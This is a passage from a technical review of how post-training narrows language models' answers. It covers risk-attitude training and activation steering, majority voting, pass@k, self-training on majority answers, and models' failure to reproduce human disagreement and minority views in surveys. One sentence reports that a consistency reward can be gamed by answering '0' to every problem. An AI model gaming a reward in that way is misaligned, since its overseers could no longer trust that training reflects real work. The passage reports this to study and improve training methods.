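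A coin flip for $100 has an expected utility of −(0.5e^−1 + 0.5), or about −0.684, the same as $38 for certain. An agent with this attitude takes the flip over a certain $37 but not over a certain $39. By the same calculation, a 75% chance of $600 is worth about $138, so the agent should take that gamble over a certain $5, and a model that refused every gamble would not match the target attitude.

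The researchers wrote "constitutions" of eight to 13 first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". A frozen copy of the model with a constitution in its prompt acted as the teacher. The student, the same model without the constitution, wrote replies to open-ended situations, and training moved its token probabilities towards the teacher's. The researchers excluded menus of two options with numerical probabilities from training so that the main test would have an unfamiliar format.

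The researchers trained two Qwen and two Gemma models, each with 12 versions of the constitution. On the main test, the students were competitive with models trained directly on its format through SFT or DPO. The researchers then changed the format, for instance by requiring a tool call or replacing percentages with words like "likely". On these versions, the best students from the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the models trained on the original format. On the Gemma models, SFT and DPO did as well or better.

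The Qwen figures make character training look more effective than it typically was, because they come from the best of 12 students. On the main test, the average Qwen student improved much less than the average Gemma student, which roughly matched its teacher. The risk attitude was not always well calibrated. On gambles close to the point of indifference, the student of the larger Gemma model answered without calculating and was too cautious every time.

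The Gemma students' caution carried over strongly to decisions about computing time, but only weakly to decisions about a user's money. Dhoot and colleagues count this as limited transfer, but it may be consistent with the constitution, under which the model should follow users' own risk preferences when handling their resources. The model should also adopt a different α if its operator sets one. In principle, then, a developer could install a cautious default and keep the model steerable.

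The one consistent side effect of training was that all four models became more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. Their stated interest in power changed modestly, and their stated desire for wealth hardly changed. Each model's average accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original model's.

*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), by Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, describes a way to change a model's attitude to risk without training it. They first mapped the preferences of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a post-trained model, by having it make 3,000 choices between two gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100. After each choice, a new random gamble replaced the rejected one. If the model's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the gambles it keeps form a sample from its preferences, with more attractive gambles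 appearing more often.

The researchers then asked the model how much each gamble appealed to it and recorded its activations, the internal numbers that pass from layer to layer. A regression found the combination of activations that best predicted the preference map. They used its coefficients as a direction v and changed the activations h during later questions:

h_new = h + c · v.

A positive c should make the model bolder and a negative c more cautious. On four standard gambles, changing c shifted the probability of choosing the risky option as intended, while a direction derived from lists of words about risk and safety had little effect. The paper gives the size of these shifts only in charts, and it may overstate them because the researchers picked the most responsive layer using the same four gambles. Still, changing c made a post-trained model both bolder and more cautious than its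 default without changing its weights.

Besides changing the model's choices between gambles, steering along the same direction changed its ratings of how dangerous 150 real-world activities were. Positive steering also made its language about misconduct milder. For example, the steered model called stealing a cable connection "a slightly more minor offense" than other kinds of theft. A model steered this way may choose a riskier option because it rates the danger as lower, rather than because it is more willing to accept danger. Asking the steered model for danger ratings alongside its decisions, as Sun and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

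## What narrowing does to majority voting

So far, this report has counted each sampled answer as a separate decision. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, instead samples several answers to the same question and returns only the most frequent one. Its benefit depends on how the model's answers are spread, so narrowing can change how well it works. Voting also narrows what the user sees, whether or not training had already narrowed the model's answers.

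### The procedure and its first results

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced majority voting over sampled solutions for problems with a fixed answer. For arithmetic, they put eight worked examples in the prompt, sampled 40 written-out solutions to each problem, extracted the final number from each and returned the most common one, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

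On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google base model, from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. The gains for other models ranged from 3 points for UL2-20B, which was weak at arithmetic, to 18 points for a version of GPT-3.

One of their examples shows how a vote can beat greedy decoding. Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. The greedy solution subtracts 20 from 60 and answers 40. Two sampled solutions reach the correct answer, 25. One subtracts both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other places the second stop at mile 45 and subtracts 20. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the solutions that lead to it. Ten correct solutions with a probability of 5% each therefore give the correct answer a total of 50%. This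 beats a wrong answer reached by one solution with a probability of 20%, even though that solution is the most likely single one.

Wang and colleagues also tested voting on solutions from beam search, which are less varied because the method keeps only the most probable partial solutions at each step. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, UL2-20B scored 23.6% with one beam-search solution and 21.2% with a vote among ten. With ordinary sampling, its score rose from 19.7% with one solution to 25.3% with a vote among ten. This suggests that variety helps voting, although the model was poor at the task and the difference on a second dataset was small.

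### When a vote helps

Suppose a single sample is correct with probability c. As the number of samples grows, the majority vote almost always returns the model's most likely answer, so accuracy on the question rises from c toward 1 if that answer is correct and falls from c toward 0 if it is wrong.

| Chance that one sample is correct | Wrong answers | Accuracy with many votes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
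| 50% | Scattered | 100% | +50 points |
| 30% | Scattered, none above 5% | 100% | +70 points |
| 30% | One shared error at 60% | 0% | −30 points |
| 100% | None | 100% | 0 |
| 0% | One shared error at 100% | 0% | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same single-sample accuracy, but majority voting raises one by 70 points and lowers the other by 30. The correct answer wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even if it gets less than half of the total, so voting works best when the model makes many different mistakes.

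Majority voting needs more samples when the top two answers have similar probabilities. If the correct answer has a probability of 35%, one wrong answer has 30%, and the rest is scattered across other answers, a majority vote over 40 samples returns the correct answer only about 65% of the time.

Voting doesn't help a model that always gives the same answer. But the gain from voting can shrink without making the user worse off. If training raises the correct answer's probability from 50% to 90%, the gain falls from 50 points to 10, while accuracy after voting stays at 100%. A single sample then gives most of the accuracy that used to require 40. Narrowing reduces accuracy after voting only when it makes a wrong answer the most likely one, for instance by replacing many different mistakes with the same one.

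### Voting across the stages of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues tested majority voting over 16 samples in their study of Olmo 3. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%, and the six RL-Zero models gained between 22 and 26 points. The final Think model, which had lost most of its variety, improved only from 93.0% to 93.4%.

They attribute Think's small gain to its 16 near-identical correct answers, which provide no independent signal. But a model that starts at 93% can gain at most 7 points. In practice the limit was lower, since every model got at least 3% of the problems wrong in all 16 samples. After voting, Think was still 13 points ahead of the base model.

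A fairer test compares models with similar accuracy. On a set of algebra problems, RL-Zero-Math and the Think model with its reasoning suppressed both started at about 49%. Voting added 15 points for RL-Zero-Math and 7 for Think, and RL-Zero-Math's correct solutions were twice as varied. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that variety among correct answers determines how much a model benefits from voting. But the base model, which started at 50% and gave replies as varied as RL-Zero-Math's, gained only 9 points.

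Their results on CRUXEval, a test of predicting what a short program will output, provide another comparison. Variety here is D, the average cosine distance between whole replies.

| Model | D | One sample | Vote of 16 | Gain | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.24 | 16.4% | 36.0% | +19.6 | 61.0% |
| Think | 0.09 | 15.8% | 29.4% | +13.6 | 65.5% |
| Instruct | 0.06 | 18.0% | 21.0% | +3.0 | 76.2% |
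| Think, reasoning suppressed | 0.07 | 27.7% | 44.2% | +16.5 | 71.4% |

Before voting, the first three models score within about two points of one another, and the less varied their replies, the less they gain from voting. The model in the last row is an exception, because it gains a lot even though its replies are nearly as alike as Instruct's. Instruct also found the correct answer at least once on more questions than the base model did, so its final answers were not uniform, but the correct ones were outvoted.

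This is probably because D compares whole replies, while a vote counts only final answers. Two replies can explain a program in almost the same words but end with different outputs, or explain it quite differently and end with the same output. Predicting the effect of voting requires the probabilities of the correct answer and the most likely wrong answer, which D does not provide.

On TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, voting reduced the accuracy of every model. The base model fell from 10.0% to 8.6% and Think from 8.6% to 6.9%. Karouzos and colleagues say that the models converge on the misconception and that the loss of variety amplifies the error. Shared errors explain why voting hurts, but the results don't show that post-training made the problem worse. The largest drop, from 12.2% to 8.2%, was in RL-Zero-Code, which had kept nearly all its variety on these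 questions. Every model's accuracy was also too low to fall much further.

### Pass@k: whether a correct answer appears at all

A model can know a correct answer, in the sense of giving it now and then, and still lose the vote. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, measures this. If each sample is correct with probability c,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − c)^k.

In the earlier example with a 30% chance of the correct answer and a shared error at 60%, a large vote is almost always wrong, but pass@10 is 97%. In practice c is unknown, so researchers draw n samples, count the m correct ones and calculate

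1 − C(n − m, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k samples drawn from the n contain no correct one.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems. On mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RLVR-trained versions. The trained models were ahead when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

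With so many attempts, some correct answers could be lucky guesses. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The researchers found the same crossover in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by chance.

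Raising the trained model's sampling temperature to match the base model's entropy improved pass@k slightly, but the base model stayed ahead. The lost solutions had therefore become less likely relative to other text. Adding a KL penalty with λ = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the model close to where it started.

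Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a base model's existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. But whether a solution counts as "new" depends on k, the number of samples drawn. A solution that appears once in a million samples is present in the base model but useless to anyone drawing 256. Part of their evidence that the solutions already existed comes from only two competition problems. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would let RLVR overtake the base model.

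Later work has challenged the stronger conclusion. In the overtraining study by Chen and colleagues, models trained with RLVR solved some problems that the base model had failed to solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a planned order or difficulty of problems can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. The results from Yue's team are therefore better read as a finding about the training recipes and open models of early 2025 than as a limit on reinforcement learning.

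Training on another model's solutions had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k that Yue's team tested. The Olmo 3 results are similar. Given 16 attempts at a geometry problem, the base model found a correct answer 50% of the time, compared with 60% for Think and 63% for Instruct, even though Think and Instruct gave much less varied replies. The base model might catch up with more attempts, but less varied replies clearly don't have to mean a less capable model.

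Pass@k is useful only to a user who can recognise the correct answer. A test can pick out the one working program among 256 samples. If a model recommends the bold allocation in 2% of its replies, 100 samples have an 87% chance of including it, but no test can pick it out for the investor who would want it.

### Voting when people reasonably disagree

Suppose 60% of people would choose a cautious option and 40% a bold one, and a model gives these answers at exactly those rates. One sample reproduces the population's split. In a vote of n samples, with n odd, the cautious option wins with probability

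Σ C(n, j) · 0.6^j · 0.4^(n − j),

summed over every j greater than n/2. The next table gives the result for this population and for a more evenly divided one.

| Votes per question | 60/40 population | 52/48 population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60/40 | 52/48 |
| 15 | 79/21 | 56/44 |
| 41 | 90/10 | 60/40 |
| 1,001 | 100/0 | 90/10 |

The model matched the population's distribution perfectly, but with 41 votes the answers users receive differ from that distribution by about 0.30 in total variation distance. Voting has much the same effect as optimising a pooled reward. For raters who split 60/40 and a model that starts out even, RLHF produces a 79/21 split at λ ≈ 0.31 and 90/10 at λ ≈ 0.18.

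The two effects also compound. If raters split 55/45, RLHF at λ = 0.2 gives the minority's answer a probability of 27%. A majority vote over 15 samples then returns that answer only about 3% of the time.

With three or more answers, the result can depend on when the opinions are combined as well as on the opinions themselves. For the earlier population of investors, split 40/25/35 over the three allocations, a single pooled reward favoured the 50% compromise. If a model instead reproduces the split in their first choices, a vote over many of its answers returns 10%, although 60% of the investors would rather put in more.

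Majority voting can also produce a combination of choices that matches no single decision style, even when the model has kept every style. Consider three equally common investors and three risks: buying a volatile fund, going without insurance and keeping no emergency savings. Each investor accepts two of the risks and refuses a different third one. Two-thirds of them accept each risk, so a model that takes a majority vote on each risk separately accepts all three. None of the investors would do that, because each relies on one safeguard.

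### What agreement among samples measures

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, define a model's self-consistency on a question x as the probability of its most likely answer,

S(x) = max P(a | x), taken over all answers a,

and estimate it by the share of samples that agree with the majority. With few samples, this estimate is too high. A model that splits 50/50 between two answers shows an average agreement of 75% when it gives only three samples, because at least two of them must match.

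Agreement measures only how concentrated a model's answers are. A model can give one answer 95% of the time because the answer is correct, because it has learned a common misconception, or because training has removed the other answers to a question on which people disagree. Treating agreement as evidence of correctness or of a human consensus therefore requires a separate reason to expect agreement to track either one.

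On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues found that agreement among a model's sampled answers was highly correlated with accuracy, and suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure. This makes sense if correct reasoning leads to one answer and mistakes lead to many. But agreement is a less useful sign if training pushes it close to 100% on every question, since it is then similar on easy and hard questions. Contested questions have no correct answer, so agreement on them can't indicate accuracy. It may not match human opinion either, since 95% agreement among the model's answers may correspond to a 55/45 split among people.

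### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also use the majority answer as a training signal. The model samples several answers to each unlabelled question, and training rewards those that match the most common one. This makes RLVR possible without an answer key, but it reinforces whichever answer the model already gives most often.

The method works well in favourable conditions. Samanta and colleagues had three copies of a small model answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again. They then trained the model with DPO to favour the reasoning that led to the majority's final answer. Llama 8B's single-answer accuracy on new questions rose from 57.9% to 77.4% on GSM8K and from 22.9% to 46.0% on MATH, a harder set. Imitating the majority's solutions with SFT lowered the GSM8K score to 42.1%.

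The trained model was more accurate with a single answer than the original model was with a vote after a debate between untrained copies, which scored 74.0% on GSM8K and 32.8% on MATH. Training that only taught the model to repeat its majority answer could not have raised its accuracy above that of the original vote, so the model had apparently learned something about which reasoning to trust. Part of the improvement might have come from learning to finish within the experiment's 256-token limit, although gains reportedly persisted without the limit.

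Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model can also earn the full reward without any reasoning, by answering "0" to every mathematics problem so that its answers always agree. Their alternative reward depends on the steps before the answer. After each step, they calculate which of the sampled final answers is now most likely under the model. A solution earns more if its own final answer is already the most likely after most of its steps, and less if a different answer is still more likely late in the solution. A separate bonus encourages less predictable steps.

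Trained with this reward and no answer key, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 51.2% on a set of mathematics problems, about the same as the 51.8% it scored when trained on the true answers. Correct solutions tended to settle on their answer earlier than incorrect ones. But a model that follows a misconception from the first step would also earn a high reward, so the method reduces the problem of shared errors without removing it.

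How soon does a wrong majority become permanent? Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied this in November 2026 with multiple-choice questions. In the simplest version of their model, each answer a has an adjustable score, and one group of G samples changes that score in proportion to

(N_a/G) · (1 − f) if a received the most votes, and −(N_a/G) · f otherwise,

where N_a is the number of votes for a, and f is the leading answer's share of the votes. Suppose eight samples give four votes to A, three to B and one to C. The changes are +0.25, −0.19 and −0.06, so A moves 0.44 further ahead of B. If one of A's voters had chosen B instead, B would have moved ahead by the same amount. The sampling noise in a few early groups can therefore decide a close race, and after that the leader tends to receive more votes and increase its lead. When all eight votes agree,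 f is 1 and the scores stop changing.

If two answers start close together and well ahead of the rest, the chance that the runner-up wins is approximately

P(Y > gap/(s√η)),

where Y is a standard normal variable, the gap is the difference between the two starting scores, η is the size of the training step and s measures the accumulated noise of the votes. When the gap is half of s√η, the runner-up wins about 31% of the time. In one simulated example with a runner-up that won 30% of the runs, the lead had changed for the last time in 90% of runs long before a typical run settled on its answer.

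In real networks, all answers depend on the same parameters, so pushing down a rare answer can also pull down one of the leading answers if the network treats the two similarly. Predictions that ignored this effect failed badly. Hwang and colleagues measured these links between answers before training three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, then simulated how the answers to each question would compete. Their forecasts of which answer would win had smaller errors than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes.

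A question counted as settled once one answer reached a probability of 95%. Training continued on 1,792 settled questions, and the winning answer never changed on any of them. A study by Lin and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found that a wrong majority is almost impossible to reverse after an early period in which the correct answer survives as a minority. Training on many questions together made the outcome harder to predict from the starting order. The answer that led at the start won 83% of the time when each question had its own training run, but only 68% when 64 questions shared one.

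These experiments used single-letter answers with no written reasoning and no KL penalty, so the timing may differ for longer answers. Adding a KL penalty would not necessarily preserve minority answers. With a reward of 1 for the majority answer and a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies that answer's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

The questions also had correct answers, unlike questions about risk or loyalty. If the same dynamics apply to those, a model that starts with a 52/48 split between two answers would end up giving one of them almost every time. Early noise can put either answer ahead, so two training runs from the same starting model could settle on opposite answers.

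## How well models reproduce disagreement, minority views and extreme answers

Surveys record how many people chose each answer to a contested question, so researchers can compare a model's mix of answers with a real population's.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers to questions from a large US opinion survey, on topics from abortion to automation, with those of 60 demographic groups. No model matched the public closely, and an OpenAI model trained on human feedback did worse than the company's earlier base models. Newer models have since replaced these, but the paper helped make such comparisons a standard test, and later benchmarks still use the questions.

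### The SimBench score

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests 45 base and post-trained models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on a combination of 20 datasets that include opinion surveys, personality tests, moral dilemmas, choices between lotteries and ratings of jokes. The prompt describes the respondents, such as online workers in the United States, and the model predicts how their answers split. The benchmark has 7,167 test cases about broad populations and 6,343 about narrower groups.

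The score compares the model's prediction Q with the human distribution P, using an even split U as the baseline:

S = 100 · (1 − TV(P, Q)/TV(P, U)).

A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting an even split scores 0. Suppose people split 50/30/20 across three answers, which is 0.167 away from an even split. A model that predicts 60/25/15 is 0.10 away from the real split and scores 40. A model that predicts 90/8/2 is 0.40 away and scores −140.

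This formula is undefined when people split evenly, because the denominator is zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average of TV(P, U) over the whole dataset. If that average is 0.33, which is typical of the broad-population questions, the same two predictions score 70 and −21.

The best model overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an average score of 40.8, while the best base model, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, averaged 15.9. Ten of the 45 models did worse than a uniform guess. Giving models more time to reason made little difference.

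### Consensus and disagreement

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and grouped the questions by how much people disagreed. They measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is the entropy of the human answers divided by the maximum for that number of options, and runs from 0 to 1. Where people nearly agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. This benefit fell almost in a straight line as disagreement increased (r = −0.94) and reached zero near a normalised entropy of 0.8. Above that, post-training lowered the score.

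A normalised entropy of 0.8 reflects a good deal of disagreement. A 75/25 split between two answers has an entropy of 0.81, and a 60/30/10 split among three has 0.82. The 50/30/20 population has an entropy of 0.94, which is in the range where base models did better on average.

Part of this pattern would appear even if base models had no information about public opinion. With the same average of 0.33, an even guess scores about 50 when people split 50/30/20 and −87 when they split 95/3/2. A model that spreads its answers evenly therefore scores well on contested questions and very badly on settled ones. Many base models scored not far above an even guess overall, including Llama 3.1 70B at 1.2. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which correcting for the order and labels of the options moved models' survey answers towards an even split, so some of the apparent opinion in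 such answers is a preference for an option's position or label, such as "A".

In a regression by Hu and colleagues, as the entropy of human answers rises from 0 to 1, the distance between model and human answers falls by 0.25 for base models and rises by 0.10 for post-trained ones. About 70% of the change in the gap between the two therefore comes from base models doing better on contested questions, as a model that guessed evenly among the options would. The remaining 30% or so is harder to explain this way, because it comes from post-trained models' predictions getting worse as people disagreed more.

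Hu and colleagues also tried to separate the loss of entropy from the other effects of post-training. Using one regression, they estimated that post-training lowers the normalised entropy of a model's predictions by 0.11. Using a second, they estimated that a full unit of entropy goes with 15.6 more points among models with the same training status. Multiplying the two gives an entropy effect of −1.74 points (the published coefficients are rounded). In the second regression, post-training also has a direct effect of +6.46 points with entropy held constant, so the net gain is 4.72 points.

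Hu and colleagues attribute the direct effect to better instruction-following. The −1.74 estimate probably understates the harm on contested questions, because the regression fits a single effect of entropy to all questions, averaging over those where people disagree and extra entropy helps and those where they agree and it hurts.

Large post-trained models still score higher overall than their base models. Post-training raised the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 13.3 to 27.6 and Llama 3.1 70B from 1.2 to 16.6. Small models often lost instead. For OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the scores are available after each stage:

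| OLMo 2 model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13 billion | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

SFT lowered the score at every model size, and DPO then raised it above the base model's score only at the largest size. However, the researchers read the base and SFT models' predictions differently, which matters a great deal when comparing their scores.

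### Does the method of asking explain the difference?

Hu and colleagues scored base models on the probabilities they assigned to the answer letters, but asked post-trained models to state percentages, such as 30% for A and 70% for B. When they used the answer-letter probabilities for post-trained models too, every one they tried scored much lower, often far below zero.

So the overall advantage of post-trained models depends on asking them to describe the population, which tests what they know about it rather than whether their own answers are distributed like the population's. The scores do seem to reflect knowledge, since across eight models they correlated at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The direct effect of +6.46 therefore combines the effect of training with the effect of switching to stated percentages.

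The switch also weakens Hu and colleagues' explanation for the entropy effect. They cite the mode-seeking account of the reverse KL, which GX-Chen and colleagues dispute. Even if that account is right, it concerns how often a model gives each reply, and a model that always writes the same reply can still state a 50/30/20 split in it.

A fairer comparison tests base and post-trained models with the same method. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) draws repeated answers from each model and compares their frequencies with five target distributions. The post-trained models were further from the targets than their base models, by an average total variation distance of 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.26 for Mistral 7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral's developers describe its post-training as SFT without RLHF, so a large increase in distance does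 not require RLHF. The base models were also unreliable, and all of them failed on both five-option targets.

The same study also changed the weights gradually. If θ_base is the base model's weights and τ is the change that post-training made to them, the researchers tested

θ_base + α · τ, for α from 0 to 1.25,

while keeping the prompt fixed. At α = 0 the model behaved like the base model, and at 1.25 its answers were even more concentrated than those of the released version. The difference therefore came from the weights and not from the wording of the prompt.

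*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) compared the spread of models' and people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The standard deviation of the base Llama 3.1 70B model's answers was 1.22 times that of people's, while every post-trained model's answers varied less than people's. In the Tülu series of models, SFT lowered this ratio by 0.63, and preference training then raised it by 0.05. About a third of the reduction from SFT brought the model down to the human level, and the rest took it below that level. Accuracy rose by only about one percentage point during SFT.

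Base models can also appear more varied because some of their answers are invalid. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found that they gave significantly more invalid survey answers than instruction-tuned models. Invalid answers are unlikely to explain the Llama result, because only 12 of the base model's 10,000 answers were unusable. However, the base model received its questions in a different format, as text to complete.

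*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of how well models predict individual choices in psychology experiments, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. It scored models by the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what the person did. Base models predicted people's responses better than their post-trained versions did in almost every direct comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But among instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

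This measure penalises overconfidence heavily, so narrowing alone could produce a gap. If a person picks an answer to which the model gave 2%, the penalty is 3.9, compared with 1.2 for an answer at 30%. Binz and colleagues therefore also checked accuracy, meaning how often a model's most likely answer matched the person's choice. Sharpening the probabilities alone would leave the most likely answer, and therefore accuracy, unchanged. Accuracy fell after post-training, so the models had also shifted towards different answers.

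### Groups and discouraged traits

These studies compare models before and after post-training, but most research on simulated respondents does not. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) notes that the studies reporting uniform answers across prompted identities test mainly or only post-trained models. Those studies can show that post-trained models answer too uniformly, but not which part of training causes this.

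The SimBench results for specific groups have this limitation because they cover five finished models. Hu and colleagues compared each model's score for the general population with its score for a specific group on the same question. Naming a level of religious practice lowered the score by 9.9 points on average. The drop was 5.0 points for political groups, 4.8 for religious affiliation, 1.5 for age and 1.2 for gender. The researchers chose questions on which groups differ most, so the usual drop is probably smaller.

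Models also did badly on traits that alignment training discourages. Even the best models were often worse than a uniform guess on a test of Machiavellianism (the view that manipulating people is an effective way to get ahead) and on conspiracy beliefs. A model trained to be honest and helpful may well underestimate how many people agree that lying to others is sometimes useful.

However, the five models did just as badly at predicting how people rate the humor of jokes, an attitude that training does not suppress. One of them, GPT-4.1, scored 61.9 on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, so the models did not always fail on unpopular attitudes. The respondents to the Machiavellianism test were visitors to a personality-test website, who may differ from the public in ways that no model would predict. Testing base models on the same questions would help separate these explanations.

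Models scored lower on choices between lotteries and on moral dilemmas than on ordinary survey questions. This gap between predicting choices and predicting stated opinions matters more for decision styles. The lower lottery scores are partly due to noise, because each lottery question had only about 17 respondents. With so few, the observed share on an evenly split question would miss the true share by about 10 percentage points on average.

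### Simulated individuals

Market researchers and social scientists also use models to imitate particular people. They give the model a persona, which may be a few demographic facts or hundreds of the person's earlier answers, and ask how that person would respond to something new. If the simulated people as a group vary less than the real ones, the model's training may not be the only cause, because prediction itself produces some narrowing.

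The variance of people's answers is the sum of two parts:

Var(answer) = Var(average answer for each persona) + average of Var(answer within a persona).

A model that gives each persona its average answer keeps the differences between personas but loses the differences among people who fit the same persona. If the persona explains 10% of the variance in human answers, the model's predictions have √0.10, or 32%, of the human standard deviation, even when every average is right. To reproduce the full spread, the model has to answer as one of the many people who fit the persona.

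*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that conventional statistical predictors, like language models, produce answers that vary less than people's. It also tested models from which developers had removed the safety training. Removing it had no consistent effect on spread, as the ratio of model variance to human variance rose from 0.85 to 0.90 for gpt-oss but fell from 0.67 to 0.45 for Gemma 3.

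Peng, Gui and colleagues ran the broadest test of simulated individuals in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They used Twin-2K-500, a dataset in which about 2,000 Americans each answered more than 500 questions, and gave each person's answers to GPT-4.1 so it could simulate that person as a "digital twin". The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's on 154 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant on 140.

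The twins' detailed personal information improved accuracy only slightly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for personas with only 14 demographic facts and 0.734 for the model with no personal information. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of the model without a persona than to those of the people they imitated. Across people, the twins' answers correlated with the real answers at about 0.20.

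The correlation depends on how much the new questions resemble the old ones. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reached a correlation of 0.59 with an open model on a German household survey. Its test questions came from the same survey as the personas, which probably made them easier to predict than questions from a new study.

Peng and colleagues also found that twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or political views away from the centre. They call this representation bias. The narrow spread of the twins' answers might be enough to explain the bias for political views. If people with strong views tend to answer further from the average, any model that stays near the average will make larger errors for them.

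Models can also shift opinions in one direction, which is a different error from reducing their spread. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports that about 45% of the people supported more deportations, while 74% of their simulated twins opposed them. At most about 55% of the people could have been opposed, so opposition was at least about 19 percentage points higher among the twins.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) explain in *Item-Mean Surrogates* how a simulation can look accurate without distinguishing one person from another. They split each answer into the average for that question and the person's deviation from it. In four datasets, the models' predicted deviations explained only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in the real ones. In all four, predicting each question's human average for everyone was more accurate than using the models' predictions.

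Randomness in people's answers does not explain most of the failure. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some of the questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variance in their deviations was stable. Most of this stable variance was specific to particular questions rather than due to a general tendency to answer high or low. The model recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

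The models' typical spread was 63%, 58% and 49% of the human standard deviation in three of the datasets, but 99% in the fourth, a US election survey. The predictions for that survey came from earlier work with GPT-3, a base model. The lack of post-training could explain the wider spread, but so could the survey's political questions. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* found that models' answers keep nearly normal variance on partisan questions but lose most of it on questions of personal judgement.

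A model can produce a realistic spread of answers without matching the unusual ones to the right people. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its answers on the new studies rose from 63% to 93% of the human level. Yet Ahn and colleagues calculate that the fine-tuned model captured less of the difference between people on a given question, 1.7 percentage points of the variance instead of 4.3. Like the model in the first section that picks an investment style at random, it can roughly match the overall mix of answers without representing any individual.

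### Lost minority answers

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, looked for minority opinions within narrow groups. They divided respondents to a 2020 US election survey into 395 groups by sex, race, education and religion, and compared the groups' views on abortion and immigration with those of four post-trained models. A group counted as nearly unanimous if more than 95% of its answers were the same.

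| Source of the answers | Nearly unanimous groups, abortion | Nearly unanimous groups, immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | almost 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | almost 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | almost 100% |

The true difference is probably larger than the table suggests, because a group of one or two people is often unanimous by chance. The survey's roughly 6,500 respondents were spread over 395 groups, an average of only 16 per group. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave more varied answers on both topics but was also the least accurate on abortion.

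Li and colleagues propose that models drop minority answers to maximise accuracy, and they attribute this to next-token prediction. Always giving the majority view does agree with a random group member more often than answering in proportion, as in the earlier 80/20 example. But their explanation does not fit next-token prediction, which rewards a model for matching each answer's actual frequency. Always choosing the majority answer helps only when training rewards a single best reply, as RLHF on pooled preferences does.

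Adding more detail to the persona did not reliably restore minority views. When the prompt described only sex, race and education, GPT-4 mostly answered that abortion should be a personal choice. When the prompt also named a religion, its most common answer was that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or to save the woman's life. Combining the detailed personas gave more varied opinions, but for women the chance that the model's answer matched a real respondent's fell from about 50% to 35%.

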